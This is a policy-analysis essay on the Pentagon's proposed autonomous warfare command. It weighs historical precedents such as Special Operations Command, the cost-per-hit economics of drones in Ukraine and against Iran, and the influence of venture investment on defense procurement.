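Arnold Punaro (2026) looks back 40 years for a precedent in *The lesson of 1986 for the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare command*. Punaro is a retired Marine Corps general who spent much of his career on the staff of Senator Sam Nunn, one of the lawmakers behind the 1986 changes. The technology is different now, he writes, "but the underlying question is much the same": what should the Pentagon do when a capability becomes central to how the country fights?

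Congress passed two reforms in the autumn of 1986, and they point in different directions. The Goldwater-Nichols Act took the service chiefs out of the chain of command. Orders would go from the president and the defense secretary directly to the combatant commanders, while the services kept the work of recruiting, training and equipping. Ten years later the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Shalikashvili, gave the act much of the credit for nearly fifty successful operations since the Gulf War, in *A Word from the Chairman*. (An independent policy analyst, David Isenberg, in *Missing the Point* (1988), had predicted that the reforms would not improve defense policy.)

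A few weeks after Goldwater-Nichols, an amendment by Nunn and Senator William Cohen made an exception to that division of labor by creating Special Operations Command, which would both direct forces and buy equipment. Congress acted because special operations had gone badly and the services had neglected them. In April 1980 a mission to rescue American hostages in Tehran brought together Army commandos, Air Force transports and Navy helicopters flown mainly by Marines. The units had never held a full rehearsal together. The commander called off the mission after too many helicopters broke down, and eight men died when a helicopter struck a transport plane in the desert. The services still gave priority to their own tanks, ships and fighters and were slow to pay for the unusual aircraft that commandos needed, so Congress gave the new command its own budget.

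Supporters of AUTOWARCOM can claim drones are in much the same position. They cut across the services, and no service would naturally put them ahead of its main weapons. Special Operations Command also buys equipment in a way that suits drones. It quickly fields equipment that is about 80 percent ready and improves the rest after using it in combat, according to *SOCOM: The Speedboat the Services Built*. By April 2026, Special Operations Command was the only joint supplier of forces to the DAWG, according to testimony reprinted by Small Wars Journal.

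The comparison is weaker in other respects. Special operations forces are a small group of people with unusual missions, whereas ordinary infantry, ships and air wings will all use drones, so a command that controlled drones could compete with almost every unit in the military. Special Operations Command also relies on the services. Every military purchasing officer there came from one of them, and much of its work consists of adapting aircraft and vehicles that they have already bought. AUTOWARCOM would need to hire or borrow a far larger staff, because the $54 billion request for the DAWG is several times what Special Operations Command spends in a year.

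The two reforms also took longer to prepare. Congress passed Goldwater-Nichols after almost four years of study, as Nunn (1992) recalled in *DOD Must Thoroughly Overhaul the Services' Roles and Missions*. Project Agincourt has one year, and Hegseth wants "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history," as quoted by Weeks (2026) in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command' To Leverage 'Super Intelligence'*. In 1986 Congress imposed a command on a reluctant Pentagon in response to deadly failures. The Pentagon itself is requesting the new command, and supporters are responding to a failure they expect in a future war.

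Joint Forces Command, which was less successful than Special Operations Command, may be the closer precedent for AUTOWARCOM. In the late 1990s the defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich proposed creating it from the old Atlantic Command and giving it the main responsibility for transforming the US military. In March 2011, after the Pentagon had decided to close it, he testified to Congress about how to continue its experiments (Krepinevich, in *Joint Concept Development and Experimentation*). Joint Forces Command could test new ideas, but the services controlled most of the money for acting on them. Supporters can fairly argue that AUTOWARCOM therefore needs purchasing power. If Congress withholds it, Hegseth's command will have the same weakness as Joint Forces Command.

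MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, has outlined three ways Congress could let combatant commands buy equipment. Full authority would give the most flexibility, but commands might buy duplicates or systems that can't work together. Partial authority would cover only urgent, specific needs. In a hybrid, the commands would work more closely with existing purchasing offices and stay under their oversight. The hybrid seems to fit drones best, since every service will use them, though it would also change the least.

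Even a well-designed command adds staff. A writer for Common Dreams pointed out that lawmakers were proposing a new headquarters for robots while the Pentagon was considering eliminating some existing headquarters to reduce bureaucracy. Supporters have not yet said which offices AUTOWARCOM would replace.

### Private money before the contract

Brose's case for new suppliers rests on who pays when development goes wrong. For major weapons the Pentagon often uses cost-plus contracts, under which it repays a company's costs and adds a modest profit. A late or troubled project then costs the company little. For cheap autonomous weapons, Brose would change the order of events:

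1. The Pentagon announces that it will spend a large sum on a certain kind of weapon.
2. Companies develop their versions with private money and demonstrate working models to the troops who would use them.
3. A few winners receive fixed-price contracts for several years, so that each keeps what it saves and pays for what it overspends.
4. The Pentagon then holds a new and larger competition, open to any company with a working system.

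Investors would supply the money because a winner could grow quickly, and they would bear the loss if a product failed. The failure of Rebellion Defense, which the Quincy Institute presents as a cautionary tale, is a fair example of investors bearing the loss as planned. Brose also argues that the Pentagon can no longer finance most of the relevant research itself. By his figures, it paid for 36 percent of the world's research and development in 1960 and pays for about 1 percent now, while Microsoft and Amazon each spend more than all the largest defense contractors combined.

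Shield AI makes drones and the software that flies them. In *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft*, its president, Brandon Tseng (2026), recalls that 30 Silicon Valley investors turned the founders down in August 2015 and that two out of 25 said yes a year later. The company looks for products that improve on the price and performance of existing ones at least tenfold, and Tseng says its V-BAT drone met that standard when compared with the much larger Predator.

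He says putting the company's AI pilot on an F-16 fighter took three years, while putting it on a Kratos Firejet, a small uncrewed jet, took 120 days. Two engineers can now build and fly one for a simple attack drone in less than two weeks, he says, because about 90 percent of the work carries over from one machine to the next. These are a vendor's figures, and an attack drone is much easier to fly than an F-16. Still, they show why software firms expect costs to fall with each new aircraft, which has seldom happened with fighters.

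Tseng's story also shows the limits of private money. He once expected autonomous weapons to be everywhere by 2035 but now expects that to happen between 2040 and 2045. He blames the delay on slow government purchasing and investors' slowness to take an interest. Investors backed companies where they saw customers, and the Pentagon was a poor customer for years.

Brose's best-documented example of the older suppliers' record is the attack submarine. The Navy said it needed 66 and in 2023 had 49. From 2014 onward, Congress put billions of dollars into the shipyards and their suppliers to raise output to two or three boats a year, each with an extra section for cruise missiles. Nearly a decade later, the yards were completing only slightly more than one a year, without the extra section, and Brose expected the fleet to shrink by three boats by 2030. He blames an industry in which many essential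 goods have "only one or two suppliers, maybe three," so a poor performer has little to fear from rivals. The Quincy Institute makes a similar complaint about the merged prime contractors.

But the submarine case does not show that a startup would do better. Nuclear submarines are among the hardest things to build, and Brose himself would keep the old purchasing system for large ships and fighter jets. His argument depends on new firms delivering cheap weapons on time and in quantity, and in 2023 there was little evidence that they did.

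Current practice also departs from Brose's plan. He relies on repeated open competition to keep prices down, but "other transaction" agreements can bypass that competition once a prototype succeeds. He also wrote that government should "definitely not try to play venture capitalist" and that growing companies need customers more than capital, yet taxpayers are now set to own 40 percent of Anduril's shipyard subsidiary.

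### Supporters who set conditions

Petraeus welcomed AUTOWARCOM in October 2026 but called for "urgent revolutionary institutional change" to go with it (Livingstone, 2026, *US military needs 'urgent revolutionary institutional change' to prepare for modern war*). In May, Petraeus and Flanagan had warned that the Pentagon might be about to make "a $55 billion mistake." In Small Wars Journal's summary of their argument (*Petraeus*, 2026), drones are wasted on a military without doctrine (agreed methods of fighting) for using them, trained units, suitable leaders or maintenance. A command with authority over careers and training could supply some of this, but not if it measured its progress by the number of drones it bought.

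Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS think the Pentagon is also concentrating on the wrong product. Buying drones "is the easy part," they write, and the side with better software to coordinate them will win more fights. They note that a Ukrainian or Russian team typically uses three to six people to hit one target with one small first-person-view drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack. This complicates Brose's argument that autonomous machines look expensive only because budgets leave out the cost of the pilots and technicians that crewed ones need. Most of today's drones also need a team, so the savings he expects depend on software that lets one person direct many machines.

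Ukraine coordinates about 400 types of drone with a system called Delta. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and its makers added functions as troops asked for them, including sharing live video, telling friend from foe, and keeping drones out of one another's way. Russia is now building its own version. The United States, by contrast, has several overlapping efforts. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google left in 2018, its main system for linking its forces. But the Navy, the Air Force and the Army still run separate programs, and companies such as Anduril and AeroVironment sell control software designed mainly for their own drones.

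Bondar and Mande propose a single coordinating layer for every approved drone, whichever service or company it comes from. An Army reconnaissance drone could then find a target and pass it to a Navy attack drone that happened to be closer. They set out five principles:

- The government should own the layer, while private companies build it to solve a problem that the military defines.
- Troops should use it in training and exercises from the first day.
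- It should accept equipment from any manufacturer.
- AI should be central to it, with regular testing of how the system behaves and where it fails.
- The military should begin experimenting with autonomy now, on its own training grounds.

To support the last principle, they argue that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" and learning from each attack. Earlier in the same analysis, they say that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, though Russia has come closest. The earlier statement makes the race look less urgent, but experiments at home would be a sensible way to find out what the machines can do, whichever statement is correct.

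In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. Bondar and Mande also want the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, even if every drone it controls is simple. Otherwise the rules could cover a drone that picks its own target but miss a program that picks targets for a thousand drones. Their rule would be stricter than one based on many campaigners' picture of killer robots, even though they want the United States to lead in autonomous warfare.

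In their condition about ownership, they partly concede Sharon Weinberger's point about companies that can set terms for the Pentagon. They write that a private company can no more own a capability this important than it could own the nuclear arsenal, because one chief executive's decision might disrupt it. Tseng says Shield AI designed its software so that the government need not depend on a single aircraft manufacturer. That answers the concern only in part, because the government could still come to depend on the company that supplies the software.

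In mid-2026 Bondar and Mande proposed that the DAWG run the coordinating layer, because a new organization has no old systems to protect. Hegseth has since planned a higher-ranking headquarters than the one they proposed. Ownership of the layer will be harder to arrange, since some of the firms best able to build it already sell competing versions.

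## Whether expendable weapons save money and win battles

AUTOWARCOM's mission includes "winning the cost exchange," and Christian Brose's plan for the Pacific depends on cheap machines being good value. Most cheap drones never hit anything, so the cost per hit is a more useful measure than the price of each drone.

### The cost of a hit

The expected cost of a hit is the price of one weapon divided by the chance that it arrives and works. In a hypothetical example, a drone costs $50,000 and has a 10 percent chance of hitting its target, so the attacker launches ten, on average, for each hit and pays $500,000. A $1.5 million missile with an 80 percent chance costs $1.875 million per hit, so the drone is the better buy even though nine out of ten fail.

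If enemy jamming then cuts the drone's chance of hitting to 2 percent, each hit takes an average of 50 drones and costs $2.5 million, compared with $1.875 million for the missile. The two weapons cost the same per hit when the drone's chance of hitting is about 2.7 percent ($50,000 divided by $1.875 million).

A drone can therefore fail very often and still pay for itself, but small changes in the enemy's defenses can greatly change its cost per hit. If the drone's hit rate falls from 10 to 2 percent, each hit costs five times as much, while the same eight-point fall for the missile, from 80 to 72 percent, raises its cost per hit by only 11 percent.

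The formula doesn't account for differences in damage between hits. If the missile's warhead does as much damage as four drones, the attacker needs $2 million worth of drones to match it, which makes the missile slightly cheaper. Against a deep bunker, small warheads may not be enough, however many are used. If a ship has to carry the drones within range of the target, the total should also include part of the cost of the ship and its crew.

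The defender's spending can matter more than any of this. If the defender shoots down nine of the ten drones with missiles that cost $1 million each, it spends $9 million to stop an attack that cost $500,000. That is a cost-exchange ratio of 1 to 18 in the attacker's favor, not counting any damage. If the defender instead uses two $5,000 interceptor drones for every kill, it spends $90,000, and the attacker comes out ahead only if the one drone that got through does more than $410,000 in damage.

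### Shaheds and the drones that hunt them

Russia's air attacks on Ukraine are the best large test of whether expendable weapons save money. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* reports that about 90 percent of Shahed-type drones failed to reach their targets between September 2022 and December 2024. At an assumed price of $35,000 per drone, Russia still paid only about $350,000 per target struck. Its most cost-effective missile, probably the Kh-22, cost about $1 million per target struck, even though almost 95 percent of those missiles got through.

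Nobody outside Russia knows exactly what a Shahed costs, but early estimates ran from $20,000 to $80,000. At $80,000, the cost per target would be $800,000, not far below the missile's. However, the Ukrainian data include decoys and cheaper drones as well as real Shaheds, so the real ones may have done better than the average.

A Kh-22 missile carries about 2,200 pounds of explosive and a Shahed drone about 110, so each pound delivered costs roughly $450 by missile and $3,200 by drone. CSIS thinks 110 pounds is enough for many targets. Large salvos of drones also tire out air defense crews and can open a path for the missiles that follow. A defender who fires Western missiles at the drones spends more on each shot than the drone cost, since a Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million and the cheaper AIM-9X slightly over $1 million.

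By the end of 2025 the drones were hitting their targets more often. The Institute for Science and International Security counted 886 hits from 5,131 Shahed launches that December, a rate of 17 percent. If a Shahed still cost $35,000, each hit cost Russia about $200,000.

Ukraine responded with another cheap drone, the Sting interceptor, which costs about $2,300, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*. On May 13 and 14, 2026, Russia launched 1,567 attack drones, and Ukraine's air force says it shot down or jammed 94 percent of them. Stings accounted for more than 300. Before the interceptors arrived, Ukraine often spent many times more than Russia on each drone it stopped, but with a Sting it spends less than a tenth as much as Russia does.

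| Shahed-type drones | Share getting through | Cost to Russia of each, at $35,000 a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2022 to Dec. 2024 (CSIS) | about 10% | $350,000 |
| December 2025 (Institute for Science and International Security) | 17% | $200,000 |
| May 13–14, 2026 (Kyiv Independent) | 6% | $580,000 |

The rows come from different counts, and the last covers a single attack with several types of drone, so the trend they show is rough. Interceptor drones made only about 30 percent of the kills in May, and Ukraine still needed guns, jammers and missiles for the rest.

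Russia has since adapted by fitting Shaheds with jet engines. These drones can reach 500 kilometers an hour, which makes them much harder for a small propeller drone to catch. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in one week of late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jets and stopped 91 percent of the other drones. About 255 jets escaped the defenses that week, against roughly 70 of the others. A jet was thus about two and a half times as likely to get through, so Russia could pay two and a half times as much for each one and still spend the same amount per drone that got through.

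Ukraine is catching up again. On December 6, its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said it was shooting down about 80 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones, though he called the remaining fifth "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). In October, Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that problems with Starlink were threatening this progress.

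These figures suggest that cheap attackers don't always win the cost exchange. Their advantage lasted about three and a half years, until the defender found something cheaper. But the interceptors are also expendable drones, so the figures are a good argument for buying them. American forces would want them to protect their bases, where Iranian Shaheds did more than a billion dollars' worth of damage in 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent.

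### A 500-dollar drone and a 100-dollar shell

Most of the drones in Ukraine are much smaller than a Shahed. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 were making 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn estimated a lower total for 2025, four million robotic systems of every kind, and expected five to six million in 2026. All three worked on new technology or force planning at the Pentagon.

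Robert Brovdi, a Ukrainian drone commander, said in Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces* that 20 to 40 percent of FPV drones hit their targets, counting only recorded hits. Miller (2026) is more pessimistic in *Are Expensive Drones Numbered?*, writing that 80 to 90 percent of the 16,000 to 17,000 small drones launched every day fail to complete their missions.

Ukraine's totals fall between the two. The government claims 819,737 drone strikes on Russian targets in 2025, as Army Technology reported, or about one for every five drones built that year. That ratio is only a rough check, because some of the drones were still in storage, reusable bombers can strike many times, and Ukrainian units earn points for the kills they record, which gives them a reason to overcount.

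The most detailed record comes from Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian drone team in 2024 and 2025. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports that 43 percent of the team's flights ended in a hit. The rate was between 20 and 30 percent when counting missions the team had to turn down because of weather, faults or interference. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of the flights. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them from taking off.

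At around $500 a flight, each hit cost the team about $1,160. That is little to pay for damaging a truck, let alone a tank, but Jajcay argues that the drones should usually be judged against other weapons that could do the same job. Most of his missions were second strikes on targets that a mortar or reusable drone had already hit. A mortar shell costs less than $100, so his team could have fired eleven for the price of one drone hit. Fewer than one mission in ten achieved something that only this kind of drone could do. He would have preferred to give the troops more mortars and a few better, more expensive drones for the rare strikes that need precision.

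This is one team in one sector, and the technology has moved on since. Ukrainian firms now sell a module for about $300 that steers the drone through the last stretch by itself. An earlier CSIS report, cited by Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Using the middle of each range, a $500 drone without the module costs about $3,300 per arrival and an $800 drone with it about $1,100. (Arriving is not the same as hitting the right spot, and Steckler adds that precision is still low.)

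The other way to avoid jamming is to guide the drone through a long fiber-optic cable, but the cable has become much more expensive. A 50-kilometer spool used to cost around $300 and by May 2026 cost about $2,500, the Kyiv Independent reported, while a radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. A drone with a full spool would have to succeed about eight times as often as a $350 radio-controlled drone to cost the same per success. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both import most of their cable from China.

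Long-range drones have fared even worse. The Ukrainian company Fire Point introduced its FP-1, which can fly more than 1,000 kilometers into Russia, in late 2024. Its chief executive, Iryna Terekh, said in June 2026 that the success rate had fallen from about 70 percent at the start to 10 percent "right now" (Trimble, 2026, *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*). If the price stayed the same, each hit came to cost seven times as much within two years. The 10 percent figure is probably not too low, since a manufacturer has no obvious reason to understate its product's performance.

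The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, found much the same in Ukrainian raids on Russia. According to a summary by Euromaidan Press (2025), Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones in a typical raid, at $20,000 to $80,000 each, and about ten arrive, often doing negligible damage. Including the drones that are lost, each one that arrives costs Ukraine between $200,000 and $1.2 million.

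Yet the raids may still be worth the money, because one drone that hits a refinery can do more damage than many lost drones cost. RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025) also reports that Russia was firing interceptors faster than it could make them. Plichta, who studied Ukraine's long-range drone attacks up to January 2025, concluded that they harmed Russia severely even though it could shoot them down. Reuters estimated that strikes on oil facilities led Russia to cut production by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day in April 2026.

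### Reapers over Iran

Most of the American experience with drones in 2026 was with an expensive one, the MQ-9 Reaper, which costs between $30 million and $50 million depending on its sensors and weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the United States had lost at least 45 Reapers in the war with Iran by mid-August, about a quarter of the fleet, at a possible cost of more than $1.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 aircraft as lost or damaged, over half of them Reapers.

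Before Iran, the Houthis in Yemen shot down seven Reapers in six weeks in the spring of 2025. The Reaper was built for places like Afghanistan, where nobody could shoot it down. Miller argues that the age of such drones is ending because even countries with limited air defenses can now bring them down. Reapers are also hard to replace. General Atomics stopped making the MQ-9A Reaper in 2025 and has said that fewer than ten "new" ones are available worldwide.

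No crew died in the Reaper losses, which matters a lot. When an American tanker aircraft crashed in Iraq in March, all six people aboard died. But the Reaper losses are a poor test of cheap weapons. They show that a $30 million drone is too expensive to lose by the dozen, while leaving open whether a cheaper one could do the same work.

The Pentagon hopes to find out whether expendable weapons save money and win battles through a program called Massed Modular Aircraft. The Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for proposals in July. Its notice, *Massed Modular Aircraft* (2026), calls the military's reliance on small numbers of aircraft costing over $30 million "unsustainable." The unit wants a cheaper uncrewed aircraft, designed from the start "with the expectation that some will be lost in combat," and hopes that large groups will make an enemy use up expensive missiles faster than it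 can replace them. Air Force general Chris Niemi told reporters in September that combat losses had sped up the effort, according to Janes.

The list of requirements is long for something expendable. The Defense Innovation Unit wants:

- a payload of at least 2,800 pounds;
- a combat radius of at least 2,300 nautical miles without refueling;
- a speed of at least 200 knots;
- one operator controlling several aircraft;
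- a full-size prototype in flight tests within 21 months of the contract;
- 20 aircraft ready for operations in fiscal 2031.

The Air Force has not set a price for the MQ-9's replacement. It will set its budget after hearing what industry can offer, an official explained in DefenseScoop's *Air Force to begin concept refinement of MQ-9 replacement* (2026), and it planned to start early design studies with several companies by the end of 2026. Whether the new aircraft saves money depends on its price and how many are lost. If each cost $10 million, losing 45 would cost $450 million, compared with $1.35 billion for 45 MQ-9s. If the new aircraft were also three times as easy to shoot down, that saving would disappear.

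Range and payload make aircraft expensive, and the Pentagon has underestimated the cost before. In 1994 it expected the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, to cost $10 million, but two decades later the price was $131 million, according to a Hoover Institution essay. The 20 aircraft promised for 2031 would replace fewer than half of the Reapers lost over Iran in under six months.

### What the Pentagon has received so far

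The Pentagon promised that Replicator, the DAWG's forerunner, would deliver "multiple thousands" of weapons within 18 to 24 months. Steckler writes that it had delivered hundreds by the deadline in August 2025. Most were Switchblades, small flying bombs made by AeroVironment that cost about $100,000 each. Most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

For his Carnegie Endowment study, former Army aviation officer Jake Steckler interviewed two officials who had worked on Replicator. They put much of the blame on how the Pentagon set up the program. It had no budget of its own and had to use the services' money, so the services insisted on their existing contracts. A committee of the services picked the aircraft. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition. This account supports giving AUTOWARCOM its own money, but it offers little evidence on whether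 the command would choose better drones.

A Switchblade is a better machine than a racing drone with a bomb attached, which complicates the price comparison. Jajcay recommends it for its precision, its ability to work at night and its resistance to jamming. Steckler disagrees on the last point, since the Switchblades sent to Ukraine struggled against Russian jamming. Even if a Switchblade never missed, each hit would cost about as much as 85 hits by Jajcay's team.

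American drones would cost more than Ukrainian ones even with perfect management. US rules limit Chinese parts in weapons, and one manufacturer told CNN that building without them is "literally 100 times more expensive." A worker at a Ukrainian drone firm earns about $500 a month, while a comparable American earns over $5,000. Putting a four-star general in charge does not solve either problem. The cost advantage that makes drones attractive to Ukraine may therefore not exist for the United States, at least until it has its own supply of cheap motors, batteries and chips.

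Anduril, the best-known of the new firms, has had technical trouble as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen of its drone boats had failed during a Navy exercise off California and that a ground test had damaged the engine of Fury, its uncrewed fighter. It also reported that Ukraine's security service had stopped using the company's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril replied that such setbacks are normal in weapons development and are not signs of basic flaws in its technology. That is a reasonable answer for the boats and the fighter, since tests are meant to find faults, but it is less convincing for Altius, which failed when soldiers were relying on it.

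*The Drone and AI Delusion* (2025), by a military history blogger who uses the pseudonym Secretary of Defense Rock, argues that Anduril's Roadrunner interceptor does the same job as the Coyote, which the Army already had, in a sleeker package. If so, the Pentagon is paying for novelty it doesn't need. But a second supplier can be useful when the first can't make enough interceptors.

Two weapons offer more encouraging evidence. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as 15 employees, copied the Shahed's design to make an American attack drone called LUCAS. The company won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and LUCAS was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. The Hornet, from a company owned by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, costs around $5,000 and can hit trucks up to 200 kilometers away. Russia's nearest equivalent costs about $68,000. Neither weapon came from an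 established prime contractor, which is roughly what Brose predicted.

Bulk buying has been slower. The Pentagon had ordered 22,320 systems through its Drone Dominance program, but manufacturers had shipped fewer than 3,000 by June 2026, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Ukraine builds more drones in a day than those manufacturers had shipped. A Ukrainian fiber-optic drone won the program's first competition with a score of 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up.

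Steckler, using autonomous drones as his main example, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration with other systems, and oversight. One technical problem is that the best object-detection software that fits on small devices performs about 30 percent worse than the laboratory version. A small drone cannot carry the computers and sensors needed to close the gap, and a drone that could carry them would no longer be cheap.

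Steckler's example of cultural inertia comes from his own career. For about a decade, the Army paired Apache helicopters with an aging drone called the Shadow, although crews found it so unhelpful that some units deployed without it. The Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for sticking with the pairing. The Army published papers praising the pairing even after deciding to end it.

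Steckler expects a major war to remove most of these obstacles but fears that the change would come too late. He would still keep some of them, including testing, and warns that cutting it back could get soldiers killed and leave troops unwilling to trust the machines. That is somewhat at odds with Hegseth's willingness to accept more risk in buying weapons, although Steckler agrees that only expensive systems need years of trials and that the military can test a cheap drone in the field and fix it quickly, as Ukraine does.

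### Hits without victory

Sceptics argue that even if the drones become cheap and reliable, destroying many targets will not necessarily win a war. Secretary of Defense Rock accuses Silicon Valley of confusing "tactical disruption" with "strategic transformation." On this view, an army also needs manpower, political support, and the training and doctrine that Petraeus called for, none of which drones provide.

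The war in Ukraine gives this argument a good deal of support. Small drones cause around 80 percent of the casualties there, yet the war is in its fifth year. In April 2026 Russia gained 141 square kilometers and, by Ukraine's count, had more than 35,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded. Both sides have become very good at stopping each other. The Iran war also supports the argument, though it involved different weapons. American forces used AI to help find and strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and Steckler sees no strategic success from the campaign.

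Supporters answer that a stalemate was a victory for the weaker side. Ukraine can't match Russia in soldiers or artillery, and many analysts feared in 2025 that it could not keep fighting. Horowitz and colleagues credit drones with much of the change since then, including the 78 square miles that Ukraine retook in five days in February 2026. At sea, Ukrainian robot boats drove the Russian fleet from its main base, which helped Ukraine resume grain exports. Horowitz and colleagues claim only that these weapons make Ukraine easier to defend. They admit that this may not bring a settlement closer, because Vladimir Putin still refuses to negotiate.

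That may be all the Pentagon needs over Taiwan, where the United States would be trying to stop an invasion. T.X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel at the National Defense University, argues that sensors and cheap precise weapons now favor the defender so strongly that the United States should build its plans around them. His *We Can't Buy Our Way Out* (2025) also points out that a weapon can be useful without sinking a ship. One study of attacks between 1967 and 1994 found that it took an average of 1.2 cruise missile hits to put a ship out of action.

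Distance is the sceptics' stronger objection. The small drones that cause most of the casualties in Ukraine fly about ten kilometers, and their pilots sit close to the front. Guam, the nearest large American base on US soil, is about 2,700 kilometers from Taiwan. None of Ukraine's millions of first-person-view drones could fly that far, and neither could the Hornet, the Shahed (which has a range of about 2,000 kilometers) or the FP-1 (about 1,600).

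Hammes replies that some fairly cheap weapons do have the range, such as Ukraine's Flamingo, which can carry a 1,000-kilogram warhead for 3,000 kilometers. He adds that others could travel most of the way in ordinary shipping containers, hidden on trucks or merchant ships until they fire. This would work for some targets, but at sea the cheap containers need an expensive ship, which someone has to sail within reach of Chinese missiles. Heavier drones with more fuel and better navigation also cost more than the ones that made cheap expendable weapons famous.

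Taiwan itself has no such problem, because an invasion fleet would come to it. The Hoover Institution essay suggests that Taiwan build a million drones a year, as Ukraine was then doing, so that each invading ship would face between 500 and 1,000 of them. A typical first-person-view drone carries at most 1.5 kilograms of explosive, which would do little damage to a warship's hull but could wreck its radar or kill troops in a landing craft. Taiwan had instead agreed to pay $360 million for about a thousand American drones, which at $360,000 each were too expensive to lose in large numbers.

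There is no reliable estimate of what cheap weapons would save in the Pacific. A later essay published by the Hoover Institution claims that uncrewed ships with drones and missiles could strike targets for a third of what it costs an aircraft carrier and its escorts. The author got the analysis from four chatbots, including Grok and Claude, and concedes that it "may be off the mark."

Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, told Forces News that drones cannot replace advanced weapons, but that advanced weapons increasingly need drones to help them reach their targets. He was discussing a war with Russia, whose defenses against drones he considers the best in the world, but the same logic would apply to China. A hundred cheap drones might destroy nothing and still be worth launching if the enemy used up its interceptors on them and the two missiles that followed got through. The relevant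 cost would then be that of the whole attack, including both drones and missiles. The need for both would also make Emil Michael's fallback plan risky. If the Pentagon gave up too many of its advanced weapons to pay for drones, it would have too few missiles to send in after them.

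## Whether private investment steers what the Pentagon buys

Investors have put tens of billions of dollars into companies that make cheap weapons, despite the weapons' mixed record in combat. Critics such as the Quincy Institute suspect that this money shapes what the Pentagon orders. Supporters say the military wants drones and investors are funding companies to meet that demand. Investment and orders would rise together in either case, so the totals show how much money is at stake but not which drives the other.

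### The money coming in

Venture capital investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook data published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The 2025 total is close to the $54 billion that the Pentagon wants for the DAWG.

The Silicon Valley Defense Group ranks the top 100 privately held defense firms and found that private investment in them grew from $230 million in 2016 to $86 billion in 2025. Its total is much larger than PitchBook's, probably because it includes firms backed by private equity as well as venture capital. The figures also exaggerate the growth, because the group appears to have traced the funding of today's leading firms backward, which leaves out companies that raised money in 2016 and have since failed.

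Some of the money isn't private. In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that invests for the intelligence agencies, is still the largest funder of defense technology, according to the group (presumably by number of deals, since its investments tend to be small). It invested about $2 million in Palantir early on. The five largest prime contractors also have venture arms, so they may profit from startups that hope to replace them.

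Anduril's latest funding round valued the company at $61 billion, according to Responsible Statecraft's *31 ex-lawmakers, staffers joined military firms in past 10 years*. That is twice its value in June 2025. Anduril is privately held and put its 2024 revenue at about $1 billion. If revenue doubled in each of the next two years, to $4 billion, the valuation would still be about 15 times annual sales.

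Investors value Palantir at an even higher multiple of revenue. In October 2026 it was worth about $455 billion, roughly 100 times its 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion. At that ratio Lockheed Martin, with revenue of around $75 billion, would be worth $7.5 trillion. Some of the growth Palantir's shareholders expect could come from selling software to ordinary businesses, while most of Anduril's growth will have to come from government budgets.

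The newcomers' share of Pentagon contracts is still small. The department commits roughly $450 billion a year to contracts. The best available figure for technology firms covers nine AI companies that either won recent Pentagon awards or own a large stake in a company that did.

| Recipients | Pentagon money in one year | Share of $450 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest primes | about $150 billion | about 33% |
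| All firms with "other transaction" agreements | $18 billion | 4% |
| Nine AI companies | $5.8 billion | 1.3% |

The nine companies are not the same as the neo-primes, and some of their money may also appear in the middle row. The main public database of government contracts leaves out "other transaction" agreements, which newer firms like, so outsiders probably underestimate what those firms receive. But even if newcomers had won all $18 billion of that work, that would have been only about an eighth of what the five primes received. The newcomers' share may be growing, since the Brennan Center found in procurement data that the Pentagon is directing more of its AI spending to a handful of technology firms.

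Any influence investors have over what the Pentagon buys has so far affected only a small part of its spending. The proposed $54 billion for autonomous weapons matters so much to them because it is new money that is not already committed to the large prime contractors.

### What investors need from the Pentagon

Critics start from the Quincy Institute's point that venture funds need a few enormous winners, which in defense only large Pentagon orders can produce. They argue that companies therefore have reason to influence requirements (official descriptions of what a weapon must do), budgets, and what people believe about future wars. If the companies succeed, their value rises before the weapons are proven, and early investors can sell at a profit even if the weapons later fail.

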